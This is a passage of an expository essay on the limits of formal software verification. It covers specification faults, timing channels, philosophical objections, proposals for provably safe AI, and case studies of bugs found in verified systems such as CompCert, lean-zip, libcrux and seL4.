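Suppose an abstract specification only requires a program to "set v1 to 0 or 1". The leaking program refines it:

| Secret v2 | Results the specification allows | Result of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v1 = 0 or v1 = 1 | v1 = 1 |
| 1 | v1 = 0 or v1 = 1 | v1 = 0 |

The specification allows the program's result in both rows. It doesn't protect the secret, even though it allows the same results whatever v2 is, because the programmer may use anything to choose among those results, including the secret.

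Refinement preserves properties of single runs, because every run of the program is also a run that the specification allows. But "the possible results are the same for both secrets" is a property of a set of runs, and a refinement can remove different runs for each secret. Jaeger and Hardin exploit this with an operation whose specification lets it return either true or false. Their implementation copies a private key into a hidden variable and returns one bit of it per call, so 256 calls disclose a 256-bit key. Such leaks can also be unintended, as *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) shows with a program that can lose noninterference when its simple stack is replaced with a published concurrent stack that refines it.

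The seL4 team avoided the problem by using a stricter definition, under which any two runs from states that look alike must end in states that look alike. "Set v1 to 0 or 1" fails this test because two runs from the same state can end differently. A specification that passes remains safe under refinement, because removing runs cannot make a condition on all pairs of runs false. But the abstract specification can no longer leave open any choice whose outcome a partition, one of the separated parts of the system, can see. The team therefore replaced such choices with descriptions of what the code does. It also had to change the scheduler, whose decisions could depend on the state of other partitions, to give partitions turns in a fixed rotation.

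Another remedy is to strengthen the definition of refinement. Noninterference follows from certain conditions on individual steps, and *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines a refinement that must carry these conditions over from the abstract specification to the implementation.

### Timing channels

A timing channel exists when the timing of observable events depends on a secret. The formula for noninterference covers only what the model includes in out(s). If the model has no clock, two runs with the same results count as equal even when one takes twice as long.

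Jaeger and Hardin give an example in which a function returns a list of user accounts, but first waits 10 units of time if the administrator's password is below a guess, and 20 units otherwise. The list is the same in both cases. An attacker who can change the guess can halve the range of possible passwords with every call, so about 20 calls are enough to find one password among a million. Ordinary processors produce similar timing differences without any malicious code, for example because they read recently used data faster from a cache than from main memory.

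This explains the gap in seL4's confidentiality theorem mentioned earlier. The verification does not model time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out. Work to close the gap is still under way, and Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that it relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software that states what the processor must guarantee.

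For cryptographic code, engineers usually leave time out of the model and treat the causes of timing differences as part of the outcome. Under the constant-time policy, as *Granite* (2026) describes it, an observer can see the addresses of memory accesses, the conditions of branches and the arguments of instructions whose duration varies. Noninterference then requires all of these to be the same for any two keys. *DALC-CT* (2026) warns that compiler optimisation can reintroduce timing differences. The method also assumes that the processor leaks nothing beyond the listed items, which the Spectre and Meltdown attacks showed to be false for many processors. A routine that returns zero for every key satisfies the policy, so this policy too must be paired with another requirement, such as equality with a reference function.

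### Specifications that are too weak or too strong

Intent can be treated as a set, because people usually find more than one result acceptable. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) takes this view. Let I be the set of behaviours that the people responsible accept, where a behaviour is an input together with what the program does with it. Let S now stand for the set of behaviours that the whole specification permits, including its precondition. S can depart from I in two ways:

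- It is too weak if it permits some behaviour outside I.
- It is too strong if it forbids some behaviour inside I.

For a sorting function, the specification "the output is ordered" is too weak, because it permits the empty list as a result for [3,1,2]. A specification that also fixes the order of equal keys is too strong if nobody cares about that order. "Each element is smaller than the next" has both faults, because it permits the empty list and forbids [1,3,3], the correct result for [3,1,3].

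Experts miss such faults in short specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written specification for the common elements of two arrays, which expert reviewers had rated "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and allowed no duplicates, but it didn't require the common elements to appear in the result, so the empty list always satisfies it. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contract for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The contract fixes the length of the result but doesn't require the result to come from the collection, so for [1,2] and [3] it accepts [9].

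Unlike a stronger postcondition, a stronger precondition makes the specification weaker, because it leaves the program free to do anything on more inputs. Jaeger and Hardin specify a function that returns the first element of a non-empty list, then write a version that returns a secret when the list is empty. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program passes. They mention a well-known example, a database of people that starts out empty and accepts a new entry only if the person's father and mother are already there, so nobody can ever add anyone. A precondition that admits too many inputs can make the specification too strong, as when a specification requires the absolute value of every 32-bit integer, including the lowest.

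Many researchers call specifications "sound" or "complete" instead, but they disagree about which term means what. For Lahiri, a sound specification rejects no valid implementation. Wang and colleagues call that property completeness and measure it against a reference contract.

A successful proof reveals neither fault. If C is the set of behaviours of the program, the proof establishes that

C ⊆ S,

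and I does not occur in this statement. If S is too weak, some of the program's behaviours may lie in the part of S outside I, and the proof still succeeds. If S is too strong, the proof succeeds for a program that stays within the narrower limits, and the acceptable alternatives that S forbids never come up.

A failed proof is more informative, because whoever investigates the failure may discover that the specification demands too much. But a contradictory specification can prevent the proof from failing, since anything follows from a contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin wrote a B specification that requires a number to equal both 0 and 1. Most B tools report it as "100% proven", because they postpone checking whether such a number exists until someone writes an implementation.

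Wang and colleagues measured how often programs pass verification with a faulty specification. They examined 7,081 programs with AI-written contracts that Verus had accepted, and 23.6% of them failed at least one test with concrete inputs and outputs. The tests derive from reference contracts that contain some errors, so the true rate may differ. Someone also has to judge whether a reference contract matches the intent, and Lahiri argues that only the user can do this. Senjak and Hofmann faced the same difficulty with Deflate, whose official standard is written in English. They could prove their programs correct against their formal version of the standard, but they had to test their implementation against zlib, an existing Deflate library, to find out whether that version described the format other programs use.

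## Requirements that resist formal statement

Senjak and Hofmann could formalize Deflate from its written standard, but many requirements have no such document to start from. Some have been overlooked and are easy to state once somebody thinks of them, while others have no useful formal statement.

*The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software* describes a forgotten requirement. An AI coding agent built a password-reset feature in about five minutes, but the link in the email still worked after the user had set a new password. Nobody had asked for a single-use link, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The missing requirement fits on one line:

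for every link t, uses(t) ≤ 1,

where uses(t) counts the successful password changes made with t. A behavioural test written before the code included this condition and caught the fault. Its author had also assumed that users would land on a login form after a reset, which the application had no need to do.

### Why some requirements have no useful formula

Sometimes nobody has settled what is wanted. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a public that wants peace and a president who thinks that peace requires a strong defence. The defence department concludes that it needs nuclear weapons, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. That task is easy to specify, but a program that performs it perfectly may not give the public what it wanted. A team can clear up ambiguous wording by asking, but asking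 doesn't resolve this problem because the people it would ask disagree or have never decided.

Other requirements depend on human judgement. Forum operators may want software that removes insulting comments, but whether a comment is insulting depends on how people take it. A rule that removes comments containing banned words is precise, but it expresses a different requirement. It deletes a complaint that quotes an insult and misses sarcastic insults that use no banned words.

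Recognising a pedestrian in an image is slightly different, because there is usually a fact about whether a person was standing there. What is missing is a definition in terms of the program's input. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and nobody knows a formula that picks out the combinations that show a pedestrian. Engineers can state narrower properties, for example that small changes to an image x do not change the answer:

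for every image x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).

But a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies this too. Labelled photographs supply correct answers for those photographs only.

A requirement can be definite and still take as long to specify as to program. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) mentions the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Its specification would have to list every rate and the conditions for applying it, and the program would contain much the same list. A proof that the two agree could catch a typing error in one of them, but not a misreading of the wage agreement that the team had copied into both.

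Some properties depend on what the program neither controls nor observes. Smith once saw a tractor that was only halfway across an intersection when the crossing traffic got a green light. It is easy to state the requirement that crossing traffic gets a green light only when the intersection is empty. But if the program has only a clock and some metal detectors under the road, the proof also needs an assumption about the vehicles, such as "every vehicle crosses within six seconds".

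Finally, a requirement may be that no attacker succeeds, without any limit on what attackers can do. A formal version has to name a class K of attackers and a tolerable risk ε:

for every attacker A in K, the probability that A succeeds is at most ε.

Suppose a bank card has a random four-digit PIN and locks after three wrong guesses. An attacker who can only type in guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. An attacker who can cut the card's power after it checks a guess but before it records the failure can try all 10,000 PINs. The designers can add this attacker to K and change the card, but they cannot know which technique they have still left out. Dropping the limits on K does not help, because no card withstands an attacker who can do anything. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that proofs about security architectures usually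 assume unbreakable encryption. He adds that engineers have to deal with every such assumption, though not necessarily by proof.

### Rice's theorem

People sometimes cite a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice to argue that verification cannot work. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "returns 0 for every input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

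To prove this example, suppose such a procedure exists. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program Q that ignores its own input, runs M on w and then returns 0. Q returns 0 for every input if M finishes on w, and never returns if M runs forever. Applying the procedure to Q would therefore decide whether M finishes on w, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs and inputs.

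The theorem rules out a single procedure that decides every program, but a particular program may still have a proof. For example, a one-line proof shows that the program "return 0" returns 0 for every input. A verification tool can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "unknown", as bounded model checkers do. For any fixed set of proof rules, some correct programs have no proof, but engineers who get stuck can often write a different program for the same task. The seL4 team designed its C code partly to make the proof easier.

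Rice's theorem also applies only to properties that somebody has already defined. The forum's difficulty is in defining an insulting comment, so even a procedure that decided every formal property of every program would not remove it.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, three American computer scientists, predicted that program verification was bound to fail. In their best-known argument, they say mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, finding errors along the way. They describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group conceded only after a third group had obtained the American result by a different method.

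The paper argues that proofs about programs never go through this process because they are long, shallow and dull. It holds that automation would not help, because a programmer who submitted 300 lines of code and got back a 20,000-line proof marked "VERIFIED" could believe it only on blind faith. It also predicts that this message would never appear for a real program, because any sufficiently large human artefact is imperfect.

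De Millo and colleagues also raise several objections about specifications:

- The requirement is informal and the program is formal, so somewhere there must be an informal step between them.
- A proof that program and specification agree is valuable only if people derived the two independently, but in practice developers adjust each to fit the other.
- Specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems and change daily or even hourly, whereas those of algorithms can stay the same for decades.

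Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, later said that it made some excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. He thought it had contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with only the most naive of its advocates. The paper has remained divisive. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, reports that a colleague told the editor of a collection of classic papers that he or she wanted it left out.

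De Millo and colleagues called it basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task, and they explicitly included the few critical applications that some advocates still hoped to verify. Machine-checked proofs have since refuted this prediction, including the proof of seL4, which is a critical application of this kind. A proof checker goes through the whole seL4 proof, so nobody has to read it all. People still need a reason to trust the checker, and here the argument about social processes still has some force. But thousands of proofs can share one checker, so its users and developers have good reason to examine it closely. De Millo and colleagues themselves recommended general components that become more reliable through reuse.

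The objections about specifications have held up much better. No checker can confirm that a formula captures an informal wish. The seL4 and AWS teams reduced the problem of independence by deriving short security properties from their long specifications, but a payroll has no comparably short property that covers all of its rules. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 essay, similarly argues that specifications for present-day applications are often harder to write than the code and take longer. It offers no measurements, but the railway's pay rates show how this can happen.

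### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station was picking up its own radar signals reflected from the moon, which had risen. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

Smith told this story at a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war and argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world. A proof relates the program to that model, and no theory establishes that the model fits the world. If the designers never thought of the moon, the specification would omit it too, and the proof could still succeed. He therefore wanted computer scientists to replace "correctness" with "relative consistency".

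His second argument is that a specification is about as likely to contain mistakes as a program. Someone who wants to factor a number C might ask for numbers A and B with A × B = C. For 14, a program can satisfy this by returning 1 and 14. If the specification then forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Requiring whole numbers with 1 < A < C and 1 < B < C excludes both answers. But no program can satisfy that requirement for a prime number such as 13, so the specification also needs a precondition.

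The specification for factoring can be repaired in this way because everything relevant to it is mathematical. For household objects, the list of repairs has no obvious end. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. The contract should also forbid the refrigerator from throwing things at whoever opens the door, and it should waive the temperature requirement if the customer puts a running toaster inside. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which a proof checker does not have.

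In 1985, Smith put the limit of verification at programs of a few hundred lines, which seL4 has since far exceeded. But his argument about models does not depend on program size, so it applies to larger proofs too. Testing is only a partial alternative. A simulation tests the program against the same model, so it would also have omitted the moon. Only use in the real world can reveal what the model lacks, and for a missile-warning system, a full test of that kind would require a nuclear attack. Smith accepted that attempting a proof is still useful, because it forces engineers to write their model down and often exposes mistakes.

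### Fetzer's category error

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory. He held that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. In his view, though, a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, and people can know how physical processes behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.

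Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) reviews the angry exchange that followed. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young replied that verification aims at accurate predictions and does not claim mathematical certainty. A physical logic gate does not always behave like the Boolean function that describes it, but rejecting the function as useless for that reason would mean rejecting physics as well. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed Fetzer for misunderstanding what a proof contributes and the verifiers for overselling their work.

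Barwise, a logician, agreed with Fetzer that a theorem about a model is not a theorem about a machine, but pointed out that the same is true of all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model and needs separate evidence that the model fits the bridge. Barwise considered models of computers better than most, since people build computers and understand them fairly well.

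Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the literal claim that no program can be verified. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, including one that runs on a physical machine, and the proof takes a single step. The argument is of little use to anyone who wants a specification that rules out some behaviour.

Fetzer's objection applies to even the most carefully checked proof, so checking proofs by machine could not have resolved it. Developers of machine-checked proofs have instead reduced how much they rely on experience rather than proof, as the seL4 team did when it extended its proof to the machine code. Daylight, who defends a refined version of Fetzer's argument, still objects when researchers write that proved properties "will actually hold when the program runs". He is right to criticize that wording, because it leaves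 out the assumptions the proofs depend on.

Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers make no such claim. They test the kernel's speed, its unverified configurations, how it works with other software, and the code that their proof assumes is correct. They also test verified code to find out whether its specification describes the interface they intended.

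### Guaranteed safe AI

The gap between model and world matters again because some researchers want to extend proof to AI systems that act outside the computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

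Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump, and the specification requires the patient's blood sugar to stay above a safe minimum. The world model has to cover how quickly the patient absorbs insulin and how a meal or a run affects blood sugar. Nobody can predict this exactly, but the model can allow any absorption rate between two limits. The proof applies to the patient as long as the true rate stays within those limits and the rest of the model is adequate. Wider limits make the assumption more likely to hold, but if they are too wide, no useful dose is provably safe and the pump has to stay off.

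In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects to the whole programme. He argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach because they would require far better models and measurements than anyone has, especially for threats that involve biology or human behaviour. He also points out that anyone can check a mathematical proof from a distance, but relying on a proof about a physical device also requires someone to inspect the device and confirm that it matches the description.

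The framework already concedes part of this, since its guarantees are explicitly relative to a world model. How much such a guarantee is worth can be put in numbers. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the model is adequate, and δ the probability that it is not. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the overall limit is about one in a hundred, and a better proof would hardly improve it, so the dispute is largely about δ. Doctors can estimate δ for an insulin pump from clinical data, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating it for an AI system that can write to millions of people, and Dickson's objection is very hard to answer in that case.

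The two proposals from 2026 for putting a verified core around an AI agent avoid most of this difficulty by limiting the proof to which actions pass through an interface and leaving out their consequences. Such a core could guarantee, for instance, that an agent sends no email without approval, but not that an approved email is honest.

### Signs that a requirement can be stated

Before writing a formula, a team can check whether people agree on what a requirement means by asking two people who have not seen the code to judge the same concrete cases, including odd ones. Anyone who accepts that a reset link works only once will agree that if a user opens it in two browser tabs and submits both forms, the two changes should not both succeed. But two people who judge a hundred forum comments will probably disagree about some of them, and any formula would have to contradict one person's judgment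 in those cases.

Another good sign is a statement that is much shorter than the program and likely to outlast it. De Millo and colleagues observed that the specifications of algorithms are concise, stable and general. The single-use rule for reset links has the same qualities, and it would still apply if the website were completely rewritten.

Everything a formal statement mentions should be something the program can observe or control, or an explicit assumption that somebody can check. For a security requirement, the assumptions include a list of what the attacker can do. Smith expected models to work best in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and their properties are clearly defined in advance, as they are in a warehouse inventory but not in a negotiation.

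A requirement that fails these tests as a whole may still contain a part that passes. The railway could not usefully specify its entire payroll, but it could require that no employee is paid twice for the same shift. The maker of a self-driving car cannot define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, but it can require the car to start braking within a tenth of a second whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in its path. The maker can try to prove that the car follows this braking rule, but it has to measure the detector's accuracy on real images.

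## Bugs found in verified software, and where they were

A bug in verified software can be in the specification, in the tools that check and build the program, in the unverified code around the core, or in the proved code itself. A valid proof rules out only those bugs in the proved code that would violate the property it establishes. Several people have searched verified systems for bugs, and where they found them shows which of a proof's assumptions tend to fail.

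### Three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several servers so the service can continue if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for which messages to exchange and when to act on a client's request. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and a server can crash between any two steps.

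The researchers read the code and the specifications, and tested the systems with a tool that imitates a hostile environment, for example by duplicating network packets or making disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Layer joining the proved code to its environment | 11 |
| Protocols | 0 |

The joining layer receives packets, writes to the disk and passes data to and from the proved code. The proofs depend on assumptions about how it does this, and most of the eleven bugs violated one of those assumptions. Verdi's layer, for example, saved a snapshot of the server's state after every 1,000 events. It emptied the old snapshot file before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data.

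Verdi also let a client hide one command inside another. Newlines separated commands, but the layer did not escape newlines in the client's data, so a request for key1 could also contain a request for key2. The server then sent two answers where the client expected one, and every later answer came one request late. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but the layer used UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. A second copy of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer value.

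One of the eleven bugs is harder to classify. When a Verdi server came back online after missing more than 500,000 requests, the server that tried to bring it up to date crashed. A function that Coq had generated from proved code called itself once for every missing entry until it ran out of stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to the environment because the proof did not cover memory use. That is a fair description of what the theorem covers, but the returning server could crash the others one after another and bring down the whole service.

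The more interesting of the two specification bugs concerns repeated requests. A client that receives no reply sends its request again, and if the request is "add 100 to this account", the server must not carry it out twice. IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not set out to prove that guarantee, and they added a comment to the source code to make this clear. On their view this is not a bug and the total is 15, but the researchers count it because applications usually rely on the missing guarantee.

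The other specification bug was in an example client for Chapar. In the example, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who sees the post should also see the photo. After testing whether the post had arrived, the program should have checked the photo. Instead, it asserted that the post was not empty, which was bound to be true.

Two of the three tool bugs worked together. IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, ran Dafny on each file and read its output. If the underlying solver crashed, Dafny printed its usual error count before reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the count, so after a crash it accepted any program, including one that asserted "false". This could happen whenever the solver ran out of memory. It happened reliably with the copy of IronFleet that the developers distributed, because that copy combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries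 and the solver could not start. In the third case, a user who interrupted verification on Linux or macOS got a message that the files had passed. None of these bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the project and looked specifically for protocol bugs. For comparison, they sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported in four widely used unverified systems within one year. Twelve were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Their explanation for the difference is convincing. A single mistake is enough to cause a bug in ordinary code, but a bug in proved code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

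Fonseca and colleagues stress that the totals for the two groups are not comparable, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also too few to give reliable proportions for verified software in general. The study left out faults in operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifiers, so it could not measure what share of bugs arises there. Undiscovered bugs are missing from these figures and from those for every system discussed below.

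### CompCert

CompCert is an optimising C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers by running them on the same input and comparing the results, a method called differential testing. Their generator, Csmith, writes a random C program that ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. If the program prints 7 when compiled with two compilers and 9 with a third, the third is probably wrong.

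The method works only if every test program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflow in signed arithmetic, after which a compiler may do anything. It also lists 52 points on which compilers may choose freely. Csmith generates programs that avoid undefined behaviour and whose results don't depend on the compiler's choices.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The first mistranslation they found in CompCert came from a function with this single statement:

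```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors miscompiled a C function that compares −1 with `1 && x`. The expression `1 && x` equals 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. That is the result if the compiler treats −1 as an unsigned number, which turns it into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which reads the C text and prepares it for the proved stages. Partly because of the bug reports, CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between kinds of integer.

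Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction reserves stack memory and stores the amount in 16 bits, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert generated this instruction with −44,432. The description omitted the limit, so the proof did not rule out the error. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted. Yang and colleagues also mention a handful of crashes but don't say where in CompCert they arose.

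Researchers using Csmith, a random program generator, found bugs in the optimising middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after faults elsewhere in CompCert had been repaired, they had spent about six years of processor time testing its development version without finding another mistranslation. This is stronger evidence for the value of proof than the study of distributed systems can give, because the same tests exposed faults in every unverified compiler. But Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the result does not extend to the code that translates those features.

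### lean-zip

lean-zip, the compression library mentioned earlier, is a more recent case, and AI agents wrote most of both the code and the proofs. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, dates the work to between 19 February and 22 April 2026. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, ran it with the coding agent Claude Code in about 660 sessions, which produced about 653 accepted changes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes ten agents working autonomously.

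One of the library's main theorems is the round-trip law described earlier, for inputs under one gibibyte and every compression level.

The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the library, to hide that the code was verified, and asked a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect invalid memory accesses. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the code generated from lean-zip, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

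The first bug was in the parser for ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item. The parser requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file, so a 156-byte file with a recorded item size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code, partly written in C++, that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, the extra 24 being for its own records. It calculated the sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

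24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which the processor stores as 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and allowed the program to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. An attacker could cause this with another 156-byte ZIP file. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and with it any Lean program that let its input choose such a size. The author reported it, and a repair was awaiting approval when he last updated the post.

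kirancodes.me presents the absence of memory faults in lean-zip as a success for verification, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. The theorem is about the data that come back, not about memory. Ordinary Lean code cannot write past the end of an array, whether or not anyone has proved anything about it, and the unproved parser had no memory fault of its own either. Most of the credit therefore belongs to the language. The reported findings also cover only crashes and memory errors, so they say little about whether lean-zip ever decompresses a file wrongly. Finally, 16 fuzzers running for 19 hours amount to about 13 days of work, compared with the six years of processor time for CompCert.

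### HACL* and libcrux

Some verified code has been in wide use for much longer, including HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code Firefox and Linux have used. Its developers wrote and verified it in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A compiler translated 245,000 lines of F* into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of supporting C code are unverified.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped develop the library, summarises its record in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the code had been proved to follow a wrong specification. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines, for instance in how they handled byte order on processors that the project did not test. Bhargavan does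 not describe the two specification errors or say how many other bugs there were, and he is reporting on his own project.

Bhargavan now works at Cryspen, which develops libcrux, a newer library written in Rust. Here, too, only part of the code is verified. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software reported three faults in the specifications and proofs. Its post was first titled *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026). The current version is titled *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* and refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs".

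Two of the faults were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method by which two computers agree on a secret key and which is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328, that is, modulo q = 3329. To send less data, the sender compresses each number to d bits. The recipient turns the compressed number y back into an approximation of the original by multiplying it by q/2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. With integer division, which always rounds down, this is

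Decompress(y) = ⌊(q·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.

Adding half the divisor first turns rounding down into rounding to the nearest number. But the specification added 1664 whatever d was. That is half of 3329, rounded down, and it is the correct number for compression, which divides by 3329. The author had apparently copied it from there. For d = 4 the divisor is 16, so the correct number is 8:

| y | Specification, adding 1664 | Standard, adding 8 |
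|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⌊1664/16⌋ = 104 | ⌊8/16⌋ = 0 |
| 1 | ⌊4993/16⌋ = 312 | ⌊3337/16⌋ = 208 |

The Rust code used the correct number, so nobody who ran it got a wrong result from this fault. For d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly when it claims that the specification is wrong on every input for each value of d that ML-KEM uses.

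The other specification fault was in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed representation, which is faster, and must convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out this conversion in one of two places. Again the Rust code was correct, and so was the English comment above it.

The code could not have been proved to satisfy this specification, because for d = 4 and y = 0 the code returns 0 and the specification requires 104. Nobody had run such a proof to the end. F* lets developers admit a proof, which means the tool accepts a claim without checking it. This is normal during development, when some proofs are unfinished or take hours to check. According to Symbolic Software, libcrux's build settings admitted the whole module that connects the encryption code to the specification, while the project's status file listed that module as verified.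 The wrong formula had been in the specification since August 2024.

The third fault was missed in a similar way. A lemma, an intermediate claim in a proof, stated that certain 12-bit numbers all fit into a single bit, although such numbers go up to 4,095. The lemma would have failed a check, but it was in a module that the build settings classed as slow and accepted without checking by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that switched the checks on.

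*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint by the Symbolic Software researcher who made these reports, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and these had more serious consequences. One mixed up the order of bytes on some processors and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another could reset a message counter to zero, so that the library encrypted two messages with the same supposedly unique number, which can let an attacker forge messages. The other four were in what Kobeissi calls formally verified specification and proof code. The checks that would have exposed at least three of them never ran, so "verified" overstates how thoroughly that code was checked.

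Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, although the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented and ran their proofs. In a separate preprint, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), he reports that the tool that translates Rust into F* for these proofs can change a program's meaning.

#### Cryspen's answer

Bhargavan's article of 12 February was Cryspen's response to the first batch of vulnerabilities, which Symbolic Software had published a week earlier. He acknowledged two bugs, both in unverified code. He had introduced one of them himself, in code that his test machines never used. He pointed out that libcrux was still a pre-release library, promised more precise documentation, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the ML-KEM faults in reply.

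His statement about verified code can still be defended after that reply, since the running ML-KEM code was correct. His description of Cryspen's process is harder to defend. He says the developers accept a change only after all the code has been reverified, but if the slow modules were admitted in every automated run, as Symbolic Software reports, those runs did not reverify all the code.

The later replies on record concern how Cryspen handled the reports. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan told The Register in March that "we did not do great with these advisories". By 25 March, Cryspen had filed its own security advisories for issues Kobeissi had found.

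Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells cryptographic audits and publishes hpke-ng, a competitor to Cryspen's hpke-rs. This is a reason for caution about its account of the two companies' dealings, but readers can check the decompression formula themselves with a calculator.

A wrong specification had different consequences in HACL* and libcrux. In HACL*, the proofs ran, and the developers had to correct both the proofs and the code. In libcrux, a correct program and an incorrect specification coexisted for about eighteen months because no completed proof connected them. Running the proof would have revealed the mismatch, but someone would still have had to read the published standard to see which was wrong.

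### Later bugs in seL4

seL4 has the longest record of any verified operating-system kernel, and the project makes a strong claim about it. In seL4's own account, testers and users have found no functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. Nor have they found a violation of integrity in verified code since the integrity proofs were finished. For each property, the count begins when its proof was complete, so it leaves out bugs that the proof work itself uncovered. The same account admits to small defects in every class of unverified code, including start-up code and assumptions about hardware and compilers.

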